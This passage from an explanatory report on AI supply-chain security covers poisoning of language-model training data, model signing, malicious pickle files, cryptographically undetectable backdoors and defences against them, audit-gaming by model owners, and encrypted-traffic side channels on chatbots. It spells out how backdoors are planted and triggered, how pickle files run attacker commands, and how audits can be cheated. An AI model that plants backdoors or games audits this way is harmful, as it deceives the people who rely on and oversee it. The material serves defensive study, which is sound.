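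An attacker can succeed by poisoning a very small share of a dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

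At a success rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

Gibberish is easy to notice, and the further training developers do before release might remove a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour in models that operate a computer. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the initial training text and used only clean data afterwards. The backdoor survived and worked more often in larger models. But when Graf and colleagues used poison to make models favour one company over another, later training removed more of the effect in larger models. The two teams planted different kinds of behaviour, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but it remains unclear how the risk changes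 with model size. All of these models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Official advice

The most detailed government guidance on these attacks is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

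For datasets that consist of web addresses, the guidance adopts the solution Carlini and colleagues proposed. Publishers should attach a cryptographic hash to every piece of raw data, and users should check it on download and discard anything that doesn't match. Publishers should also revisit the addresses periodically and either remove changed items or flag them for review. Review could recover some of the harmless images that strict checking discards, because the publisher can then issue a new hash for an image that was merely resized.

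For snapshots of sites like Wikipedia, the agencies recommend capturing pages in random order or freezing edits until reviewers have checked them. They also advise developers to sign their datasets, so that users can tell who published each version, and to keep a tamper-evident record of changes.

The advice is weakest on text that developers crawl from the open web, which has no trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. That makes the attack harder for someone who controls a few domains, but an attacker who is already posting comments on 190,000 pages could repeat the same claim on all of them. The agencies also want publishers to certify that their data contains nothing malicious, but concede that filtering such data is "a best-effort endeavor".

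According to the guidance, organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly should avoid it until better ways of establishing trust exist. Few language model developers could follow that advice. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb, two large open training sets.

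## Signatures for model files

People who download trained models, like those who download datasets, need to know whether the files are the ones the maker released. Public hubs such as Hugging Face host millions of models, and many developers build on one of them because training their own would cost too much. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account or breaks into the hub can replace a popular model with an altered one. An attacker can also upload a different model under a name that differs from the original by one letter. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues pointed out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that nothing on the hubs showed whether an uploaded model matched the one produced by training.

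The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software, released a tool that lets publishers sign their models. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work, and version 1.0 came out in April 2025. In June, the group published the signature format as the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification.

### Model files that run code

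Altered weights can make a model misbehave, but some model files can do damage before the model has answered a single query. The best-known example is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a short program that Python runs to rebuild the saved object. Most of its instructions are harmless, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. But rebuilding a complicated object sometimes requires calling a function, so the format also has instructions that import almost any Python function and call it. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, show how an attacker can use them:

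1. One instruction imports Python's "system" function, which runs operating system commands.
2. The file supplies a command, for example one that downloads a program from the attacker's server and starts it.
3. Another instruction calls the function with that command.

The rest of the file can rebuild the model as usual, so the user may notice nothing. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that stole login details or gave an attacker remote control of the computer.

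Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by storing only the weights. But pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9 percent of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025, and Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3 percent of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The later figure leaves out older repositories, so the difference doesn't show how quickly developers are giving up pickle.

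Restricted loaders make pickle safer by calling only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, has loaded files this way by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. But Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15 percent had a model that PyTorch's loader would reject. Some libraries turn the restricted loader off so that their models will work.

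Another option is to scan a file for dangerous functions before opening it. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues. Scanners can also miss attacks. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by a code number instead of its name, and an attacker can change the table that matches numbers to functions. The scanner ModelScan missed every attack of this type that the researchers tried. Their own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in their collection and wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of the harmless ones, although attackers can now look for gaps in it too.

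Even if everyone switched to Safetensors, an attacker could still change the weights. Google (2025) describes a model's weights as impossible to inspect, so users need a way to check that the files they received match the publisher's originals.

### How signing works

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file that describes the network, and a tokenizer that splits text into the pieces the model reads. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason to sign the model as a whole.

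The publisher therefore signs a manifest, which is a list of all the files and their hashes. For a small language model it might look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight digits:

| File | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| config.json | 4b1f09c2 |
| tokenizer.json | e07a5d31 |
| weights-1.safetensors | 92c6b8f4 |
| weights-2.safetensors | 1d83e6a0 |

By default, the signing tool uses Sigstore, a public service for signing software. The publisher types one command, and the tool does the following:

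1. It hashes each file and writes the manifest in a fixed format.
2. It generates a new pair of keys and asks the publisher to log in to an existing account, for example at GitHub.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, confirms the login and issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the new public key belongs to that account. The certificate soon expires.
4. The tool signs the manifest with the private key and then deletes the key.
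5. It records the signature and certificate in a public log called Rekor.
6. It saves the manifest, signature, certificate and proof of the log entry in one small file, which the publisher posts next to the model.

Someone who downloads the model gives the tool the model's folder, the signature file and the name of the account that should have signed it. The tool then makes four checks:

1. Fulcio issued the certificate, and it names the expected account.
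2. The signature on the manifest is valid under the public key in the certificate.
3. The log contains the entry, and the publisher signed before the certificate expired.
4. The hashes of the downloaded files match those in the manifest.

If any check fails, the tool rejects the model. In a demonstration by Red Hat, an IBM language model passed, then failed after the tester deleted its configuration file.

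Because the tool deletes the private key after one use, nobody can steal it later. But a thief who breaks into the publisher's account can get a new certificate and sign an altered model. The log doesn't prevent this, but it does keep a public record of the signature. According to the Sigstore documentation, account owners can monitor the log for signatures made in their name. An owner who finds one he didn't make knows that someone has misused the account, but the thief's entry will go unnoticed if nobody checks the log.

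The log has to be trustworthy too. Its entries form a Merkle tree, like the one described for datasets, so the proof in the signature file is a short list of hashes that connects the entry to the root. The log's operator can also prove that a new root covers everything an older root covered. If the operator deleted an entry, this proof would be impossible to produce, and anyone who had kept the older root could detect the deletion. As with lists of dataset hashes, users would have to compare roots to catch an operator who showed different logs to different users.

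Users have to know which account to expect, because an attacker can sign an altered model with their own account, and then only the first check will fail. An attacker who controls the hub can also delete the signature file, which works if the user accepts unsigned models, or offer an old version that has a known flaw but a valid signature.

Publishers who don't want to rely on Sigstore can use their own long-term keys or certificates from their company (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). In both cases, PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* calls for elliptic-curve keys and uses a standard curve, secp256r1, as the example. Publishers may need to replace these keys if the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 turn out to concern elliptic curves.

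### Who signs models and who checks them

NVIDIA is the clearest example of routine signing. It has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Later that year, HiddenLayer reported that Google was building a signing prototype. Nobody seems to have published a survey of how many other developers sign their models in 2026.

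NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. Users can also easily mistake a publisher's signature for the developer's. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue puts a "Signed" badge on a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not that they match what Meta released.

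There are no published figures on how often users verify signatures. The record for dataset hashes is discouraging, since most of the popular download scripts for PubFig and FaceScrub ignored the published ones. CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it. Checking a pickle file after loading it is too late, because any code in the file will already have run.

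Verifying a very large model also takes time. A processor that hashes one gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes for a one-terabyte model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that such delays make it impractical to sign and verify a model at every stage of its life, and proposes hashing on graphics processors instead. The OMS approach saves some time because the tool can hash several files at once and users can check only the files they need.

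### Hiding a signature check inside a classifier

A valid signature shows who published a model, but CoSAI stresses that it doesn't guarantee the model's performance, fairness or robustness. If the publisher is the attacker, a backdoored model will still carry a valid signature. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that finding a backdoor by testing the model or studying its weights can be infeasible.

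In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well in the bank's tests, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it make tiny changes to any application so that the model approves it. The company sells this service to applicants.

The simplest backdoor of this kind would respond to a fixed secret pattern, but anyone who found the pattern in the weights could use it. A digital signature solves this problem for the attacker, because checking a signature requires only the public key. He treats the input as three parts: a single bit y, a block of n bits called σ that is long enough to hold a signature, and everything else, called w. He builds the public key into the model and keeps the private key. For each input, the altered model does the following:

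1. It checks whether σ is a valid signature on w and y.
2. If it is, the model gives the answer that y encodes, for example "approve" for 0 and "reject" for 1.
3. If it isn't, the model gives the same answer as the original model.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker takes any input, sets y to the answer he wants, signs w and y with his private key, and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. A one-megapixel photograph contains three million colour values, so a 512-bit signature and the bit y would fit into the lowest bits of 513 of them without visibly changing the image.

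The altered model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a message and a valid signature on that message. A tester who finds such an input without the private key has therefore forged a signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, then so is finding one of these trigger inputs.

This is true even if the tester has read every weight, because the weights contain only the public key. It is also true if he has collected many triggered inputs, because old signatures don't help anyone forge new ones.

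The user usually can't erase the backdoor by training the model a little more, either. Training adjusts each weight according to how it affects the model's answers on the training examples. None of those examples contains a valid signature, so the signature check never affects the answers, and training typically doesn't change it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make any network resist further training. They run three copies of the network side by side and output the majority answer. The copies are identical, so changing one weight can change at most one vote, which leaves the majority answer the same. Gradient descent, the standard training method, therefore leaves every weight unchanged.

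### Backdoors that full inspection cannot reveal

A tester with black-box access, who can only send queries to the model, cannot tell that it contains a signature check. An inspector with white-box access, who can also see all the weights, still can't find a trigger, but may notice that part of the network is checking signatures, which would be reason enough to reject the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed another backdoor that is undetectable even with white-box access. It works in a simpler kind of network, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. Each unit in this layer computes

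cos(2π(g·x + b))

where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers, and b is a random offset. The expression g·x means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Training decides only how much each unit counts towards the answer.

The attacker chooses a secret list of numbers, s, and draws each g from a distribution in which g·s is always very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 3.5 or −1.5. To trigger the backdoor, he adds s to the input. Since g·(x + s) = g·x + g·s, this adds nearly a half-integer to the number in brackets. Multiplying by 2π turns that into a number of full turns plus about half a turn, which changes the sign of the cosine. Every unit in the layer changes sign, so the model's answer reverses.

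An inspector would need to distinguish the attacker's lists from ordinary random ones, which is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The customer could prevent this by supplying the random numbers himself, as long as he can verify that the company used them.

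The two constructions have different strengths:

| | Signature check | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Any classifier | Networks with one random layer |
| Tester with black-box access | Detects nothing | Detects nothing |
| Inspector with white-box access | May notice the check, but cannot find a trigger | Detects nothing |
| Someone who has seen a triggered input and its original | Cannot make new triggers | Can subtract one from the other to get s, and trigger any input |
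| Hardness assumption | Nobody can forge signatures | Lattice problems are hard |

The paper left open whether one backdoor could have the advantages of both. The random-features result doesn't apply to today's large models, because their training changes every layer.

An attacker needs more than poisoned training data to plant backdoors as strong as these. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so these attackers cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

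Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The model and the defender both learned the secret rule when it was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which Kaneko acknowledges can be hard to get. Still, the result means that a publisher, who can set the weights directly, is more dangerous in this respect than an outsider who poisons labels.

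### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Users may be able to remove a backdoor even if it is undetectable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their method builds on 1980s research on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, and is wrong on 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. A user wants to know 27 + 58 but suspects the program gets that sum wrong. He picks a random number, say 81. He asks for 27 + 81 and gets 08, then asks for 58 − 81 and gets 77. He then asks for 08 + 77 and gets 85, which is the right answer because the 81s cancel out.

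The program is right on all three questions about 61 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). If the user repeats the procedure with many different random numbers and takes the most common result, he will almost certainly be right, without having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

A similar trick works on a machine learning model if the true answers follow a simple pattern. Suppose they are close to a linear function, which changes at a constant rate along any straight line. To get a safe answer for a suspicious input, the defender does the following:

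1. He picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one.
2. He asks the model for its answers to those two inputs.
3. He works out what the answer to the suspicious input would be if the answers change at a constant rate along the line.
4. He repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results.

For example, if the two inputs are 4 and 6 units away from the suspicious one, and the model's answers are 10 and 14, then the answer rises by 2 per unit and should be 2 at the suspicious input. The model never receives the suspicious input, so a trigger hidden in that input has no effect.

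The defender has to choose the two inputs so that each, taken alone, is equally likely to be any possible input. The model is accurate on most inputs, so it will usually be right about both. An older defence adds random noise to the suspicious input and averages the model's answers. It lacks this advantage because the noisy versions all lie close to the original, and an attacker can corrupt the model's answers in that whole area.

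The drawback is that small errors grow. If the model's answers in the example had been 10.1 and 13.9, the result would have been 2.5 instead of 2. In the basic version, errors can grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. They grow much faster in the version for polynomials, which can describe more complicated patterns.

For some other functions, including shallow decision trees with yes-or-no inputs, the defender can produce an entire clean model. He uses the suspicious model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses fresh, trusted data to measure how much each one matters. The attacker can't hide the important combinations because the suspicious model is accurate on average.

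None of these methods requires trusting the model. The defender can measure its average accuracy on a small set of fresh examples. But he must assume that the true answers follow one of these patterns. That is a strong assumption, and nobody has shown that it holds for recognising objects in photographs or for writing text. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such defences could one day work on real models. They show that an undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily permanent, but they don't yet give someone who downloads a language model a way to clean it.

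### Certificates about a model's properties

The OMS format leaves room for publishers to add signed claims about a model, such as its score on a test. The signature shows who made the claim, but not whether it is true. Cryptographers have therefore developed ways to prove such claims, even for models their owners want to keep secret.

These methods combine commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is a short value that a model's owner publishes so that he can't later claim to have chosen a different model. It doesn't reveal the model. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An insurance company could use both to prove that its secret model for deciding claims is 95 percent accurate on an auditor's data. Later, it could prove to each customer that the same model decided his claim.

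Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, examined nine published schemes of this type and found six at least partly vulnerable to an attack that doesn't break any of the cryptography. The proofs cover only how the model performs on one particular dataset. If the company sees that dataset before it commits to a model, it can cheat as follows:

1. It puts the auditor's examples, with the correct answers, into its own training data.
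2. Around each of them, it adds slightly different examples labelled "deny".
3. It trains a decision tree on this data in the normal way.

The resulting model has memorised the auditor's examples and denies nearly every other claim. The company can prove that the model is accurate on the audit data, and even that it followed the training procedure correctly. In experiments with this kind of attack, a model could score over 99 percent in the audit and less than 30 percent on new data from the same source. Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't reliably expose the attack, because the company can add extra copies of the auditor's examples until standard statistical tests find no difference.

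The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws and reveals random examples. Luck and colleagues calculate how many examples this takes. Suppose the auditor wants a model that is wrong at most 5 percent of the time. He tests it on 10,000 new examples and accepts it if it gets no more than 7 percent of them wrong. A model whose true error rate is above 9 percent then has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing. He needs new examples for every audit because companies may have learned the old ones.

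This remedy doesn't work for every property. One of the nine schemes proves that a company trained its model with differential privacy, a method that adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one person in the training data. A company can enter the same person's record many times, which weakens that person's protection but leaves the proof valid. Drawing new audit data doesn't help, because the company chooses the training data. The researchers suggest that each person could sign their record, so that the company could prove it used no record twice, but they have not worked out how to do this efficiently.

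Even a well-run accuracy audit would not reveal the signature backdoor that Goldwasser and Kim's team described. The auditor's random examples will practically never contain a valid signature, so the backdoored model will score the same as the original. The company can commit to the backdoored model, pass the audit without cheating, and then use its private key to get any decision it wants.

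## What encrypted chatbot traffic reveals

Most people use language models through a chatbot that runs on a company's server and sends its answers over an encrypted connection. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can't read the text but can see how long each encrypted message is and when it arrives. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, showed that this can be enough to tell what a conversation is about.

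Length and timing are side channels, so an attacker who uses them doesn't need a weak cipher or a stolen key. Researchers had already used packet sizes and timing to work out which websites people visited over encrypted connections, and *SparSEEty* (2026) describes an attack that reads prompts from a processor's memory traffic.

### How TLS exposes length

Chatbots use TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. The current specification, Rescorla's *RFC 9846* (2026), describes version 1.3. A connection works roughly as follows:

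1. The user's browser and the server agree on a secret key through a key exchange.
2. The server signs the exchange and sends a certificate that links its public key to its domain name. The browser checks both.
3. Each side divides what it sends into pieces called records and protects each record with authenticated encryption, often AES-GCM.

AES-GCM turns each byte of plaintext into one byte of ciphertext. TLS then adds 22 bytes to every record: a 5-byte header, a 1-byte content type, and a 16-byte authentication tag. Unless the sender adds padding, an observer can subtract 22 from the size of a record to get the exact size of its content, no matter how strong the key exchange is.

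A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and chatbots usually send tokens as soon as they are ready so that the user can start reading. This gives the observer a long list of sizes and arrival times. If the server sent each answer in one piece, the observer would learn only its total length.

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* shows this with a recorded answer about Portugal. The token "Port" travelled in a packet of 95 bytes and the next token, "ug", in one of 93. Subtracting the letters leaves 91 bytes both times. With the same overhead, the sentence "I need more details about your rash." would look like this to an observer:

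| Token | Characters, including any space before the word | Packet size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 92 |
| need | 5 | 96 |
| more | 5 | 96 |
| details | 8 | 99 |
| about | 6 | 97 |
| your | 5 | 96 |
| rash | 5 | 96 |
| . | 1 | 92 |

### The token-length attack

The sentence comes from *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), in which Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tried to reconstruct text from such lists of token lengths. Some services, including ChatGPT's website at the time, sent the whole answer so far with each new token, so the packets grew steadily. The researchers found each token's length by subtracting each packet's size from that of the next.

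Many sentences fit any given list of word lengths. If someone knows only that a sentence reads "She has a … and a …", with a four-letter noun and then a five-letter one, there are almost 800,000 possibilities. The researchers therefore trained a language model to translate lengths into likely English. One copy guessed the opening sentence, and another guessed each later sentence using the previous guess. They trained both on answers from GPT-4, because chatbots often reuse the same phrases. For the example above, the guess was "I need some details about your rash."

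The attack reconstructed 27 percent of answers accurately and found the topic of 53 percent. The standard for finding the topic was lenient. When an answer warned that alcohol harms "liver function", a guess of "sleep patterns" counted as a success. Weiss and colleagues reported slightly higher figures in an earlier version of the paper, but those figures covered only the first sentence or so of an answer. Over whole answers, the share of close reconstructions fell from 29 percent to 5 percent.

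Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied widely with other prompts and models. It also pointed out that the attacker cannot check whether a guess is right. Several providers have since changed how they send tokens, and *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the original attack as ineffective under current conditions.

### The Whisper Leak experiment

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, set themselves an easier task. They didn't try to recover any text, only to tell whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. They did the following for each of 28 commercial models:

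1. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times.
2. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora.
3. They recorded the size and arrival time of every encrypted record in the answers.
4. They trained classifiers to separate the money-laundering conversations from the others, using 80 of the 100 versions.
5. They tested the classifiers on the 20 versions they had held back.

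They tried three kinds of classifier: a set of decision trees, a recurrent neural network, and a small language model adapted to read sizes and times instead of words. No classifier was best for every service. Sizes alone were usually almost as informative as sizes and times together.

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of the topic's conversations that the classifier flags. The overall score averages precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and guessing would score about 50 percent in this test. Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97 percent.

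However, unlike real traffic, the test contained almost as many conversations about money laundering as about everything else. If one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of the others raises about 100 false alarms for every real case. The researchers therefore projected precision for traffic with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the topic. The table shows six of the models.

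| Model | Overall score | Precision when catching 20% | Precision when catching 50% | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 99.1% | 100% | 10.5% | 4.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 55.3 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.2 |

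For 17 models, the projected precision was 100 percent when the classifier caught a fifth of the target conversations, but that doesn't rule out false alarms. For Qwen2.5 Plus, precision drops from 100 percent to 10.5 percent, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary test conversations would cause. That rate equals 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, compared with an average of 0.5 correct detections.

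A test of that size can't rule out that the classifier is much less accurate than it appears. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations would have about a one in ten chance of raising no false alarms in the test. In real traffic, even if it caught half of the target conversations, about 95 percent of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that their figures are extrapolations and recommend interpreting them conservatively.

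### What a network observer could learn

Microsoft's blog post on *Whisper Leak* (2025) names governments, internet providers and people on the same Wi-Fi network as possible attackers. They could look for users who ask about protests, banned books or elections. The attacker has to choose a topic in advance, collect example conversations from the same chatbot, and train a classifier on them. The attacker then learns which connections probably carried that topic, but not what the user wrote.

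The experiment tested only one topic, and each conversation had one question and one answer. An observer who follows someone for weeks could wait for several flags before acting, which would reduce false alarms. More training data would also help. When the researchers collected about 121,000 conversations with GPT-4o, their classifiers kept improving as they used more of the data. But real users' questions are more varied than 100 versions of one question, and networks add noise.

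*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers traffic analysis as a way for companies to find AI agents that employees use without permission. It notes that this requires a place on the network to record traffic and a trained model for each agent and provider, and still gives only a probable answer. An eavesdropper faces the same limitations, although a government that monitors an internet provider already has a place to record traffic.

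### Padding, batching and filler

The simplest defence is to add random characters to each message. Cloudflare did this in 2024 with an extra field that the user's software ignores. In its example, the token " a" comes with 29 characters of filler and the token " southern" with two, so the shorter token travels in the longer message.

McDonald and Bar Or told providers about their attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI, Mistral and Microsoft all used random padding. Other providers declined to act or didn't reply. According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page of documentation for programmers, the padding adds a small amount of data. It is on by default, but developers can turn it off if they trust the network.

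A second defence, batching, sends several tokens together, so the observer sees fewer sizes and times. The third is to insert fake messages at random intervals. McDonald and Bar Or measured padding on live traffic and simulated the other two on recorded traffic. Their summary uses GPT-4o mini, for which the defences worked unusually badly:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
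| Random padding (Microsoft's service) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Batches of five tokens (OpenAI's service) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in chunks |
| Fake messages (OpenAI's service) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Microsoft nevertheless concluded that padding had weakened the attack on its own service enough that it was no longer a practical risk. This conclusion is more plausible than it may seem from a score of 92.9 percent. In the main experiment, the same model scored 93.4 percent on Microsoft's service, but its projected precision was only 1.5 percent when the classifier caught a fifth of the target conversations. Small differences near the top of the scale matter a great deal when the topic is rare.

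Batching worked better for most other models, and batches of five tokens removed most of the risk in the simulations. But Qwen2.5 Plus already sent 4.4 tokens per message and still scored 99.1 percent, so providers need to test batching on their own service. Very large batches also make the chatbot feel slow.

Padding doesn't hide timing, which *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) treats as a separate mechanism that needs its own defence. Timing can reveal a lot if a provider uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Predictable text passes the check in longer runs, so the timing of the answer depends on its content. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) summarises an experiment in which attackers used these patterns to identify a user's query from a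 set of 50. Depending on the type of speculative decoding, they were right between 24 and 99.6 percent of the time even when the model's answers were highly random, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

Random delays hide timing only partly. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) studies attackers who time a service's responses to find out whether another user recently sent the same text, and shows that they can overcome the delays by comparing many responses. Sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate is a much stronger defence. According to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026), one version of it, Tamaraw, puts a provable limit on the attacker's accuracy. But the server must send filler whenever the model is slow and hold tokens back whenever it is fast. McDonald and Bar Or preferred fake messages because these don't delay the text.

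Padding also protects only the connection it is applied to. Many companies build medical or legal chatbots on another provider's model and pass its answers to their users. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common arrangements of this kind and found full defences in only one. They then attacked medical and legal applications by sending their own questions, recording the traffic, and finding the recordings most similar to a victim's. A language model used the matching conversations to guess the victim's question and answer. On average, the guesses recovered about 70 percent of the information in a conversation. The narrow subject matter helped, because an attacker who knows every conversation is about medical symptoms has much less to guess.

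### Follow-up work in 2026

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether traffic reveals more than a single topic. They recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models and trained classifiers to recognise six kinds of request, such as writing code, summarising a text or solving a mathematics problem. The classifiers used only the encrypted answers and were tested on prompts that weren't in their training data. They were right 67.4 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. They most often confused code with mathematics, probably the result of models tending to write similar step-by-step answers for both.

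The traffic also showed which of the ten models was answering, with 97.7 percent accuracy. The most useful clue was the pattern of bursts, which combines the size of each group of packets with its timing. Removing either the packet-size or the timing measurements alone barely affected accuracy, because the bursts contain much of the same information.

The researchers also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, from fixing software to analysing contracts. Classifiers identified the task with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. Without information about sizes, their accuracy was still 54 to 59 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing, because different tasks produce different patterns of requests and pauses. Padding alone would therefore not hide what the agents were doing.

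These experiments used only 60 different prompts for the chatbot conversations, and the models ran on the researchers' own server, which sent each piece of text separately. The results show what encrypted traffic reveals without padding or batching, but not how much an observer could learn from a commercial service that uses both.

### What the definition of secrecy leaves out

None of these attacks contradicts the security proofs for authenticated encryption, because the game that defines secrecy uses two messages of equal length and does not model timing.

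Streaming makes the omission more serious. "Please describe your rash in detail." and "I need more details about your rash." both have 36 characters. If a chatbot sent each sentence in one packet with the overhead from Cloudflare's recording, both packets would be 127 bytes, and an observer could not tell them apart by size. Sent token by token, the first sentence produces seven packets of 97, 100, 96, 96, 94, 98 and 92 bytes, while the second produces eight, starting with 92 and 96. The encryption hides the content of every record in both cases, but the sizes differ when the chatbot's designers choose to spread one answer over many records.

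TLS 1.3 lets the sender pad a record before encrypting it, but doesn't specify how much padding to add. Jeliński (2022), in *TLS1.3 record padding*, quotes the standard's explanation that choosing a policy is "beyond the scope" of the document. He had noticed that Java's TLS software added exactly 16 zeros to every record. This used bandwidth without hiding the length of the data, since an observer can subtract a fixed amount.

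In *Possible timing attack on TLS 1.3 padding mechanism*, a thread on the mailing list of the group that develops TLS, one participant argued that the application is the best place to add padding. The TLS software handles only bytes, but a chatbot's developers know that they are sending short words and can choose padding long enough to disguise them.

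## Keeping model weights encrypted during use

TLS protects data travelling between a user and a chatbot's server, but the company that runs the server also has to protect the model's weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying and train away its safety limits. Encrypting stored weights is easy, but running the model without exposing them is much harder. In 2025, researchers showed that the main hardware protection for weights in use fails against someone who can open the server's case.

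### Encrypting weights on disk

Companies usually encrypt large files with two keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption:

1. The developer's software generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. It sends the data key to a key service, a system that holds other keys and never lets them out.
3. The key service encrypts the data key with a second key and returns the result, the wrapped data key.
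4. The software stores the wrapped key next to the encrypted weights and deletes the original.

To load the model, a server sends the wrapped key to the key service, which checks that the server has permission and returns the data key. Only a few dozen bytes pass through the key service, however large the model is. The developer can withdraw a server's access by changing a permission, and can replace the second key without encrypting the weights again.

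Model weight files can exceed the roughly 69 gigabytes that AES-GCM can encrypt under one nonce. Software therefore has to split a one-terabyte file into at least 15 pieces and give each its own nonce.

Encrypting stored weights protects them if a disk is stolen or a backup leaks. But the chip ordinarily needs the unencrypted weights to multiply them by the network's inputs, and methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models. The server therefore decrypts the weights when it loads the model, and they stay readable in its memory while the model runs. An intruder who controls the server's operating system can copy them.

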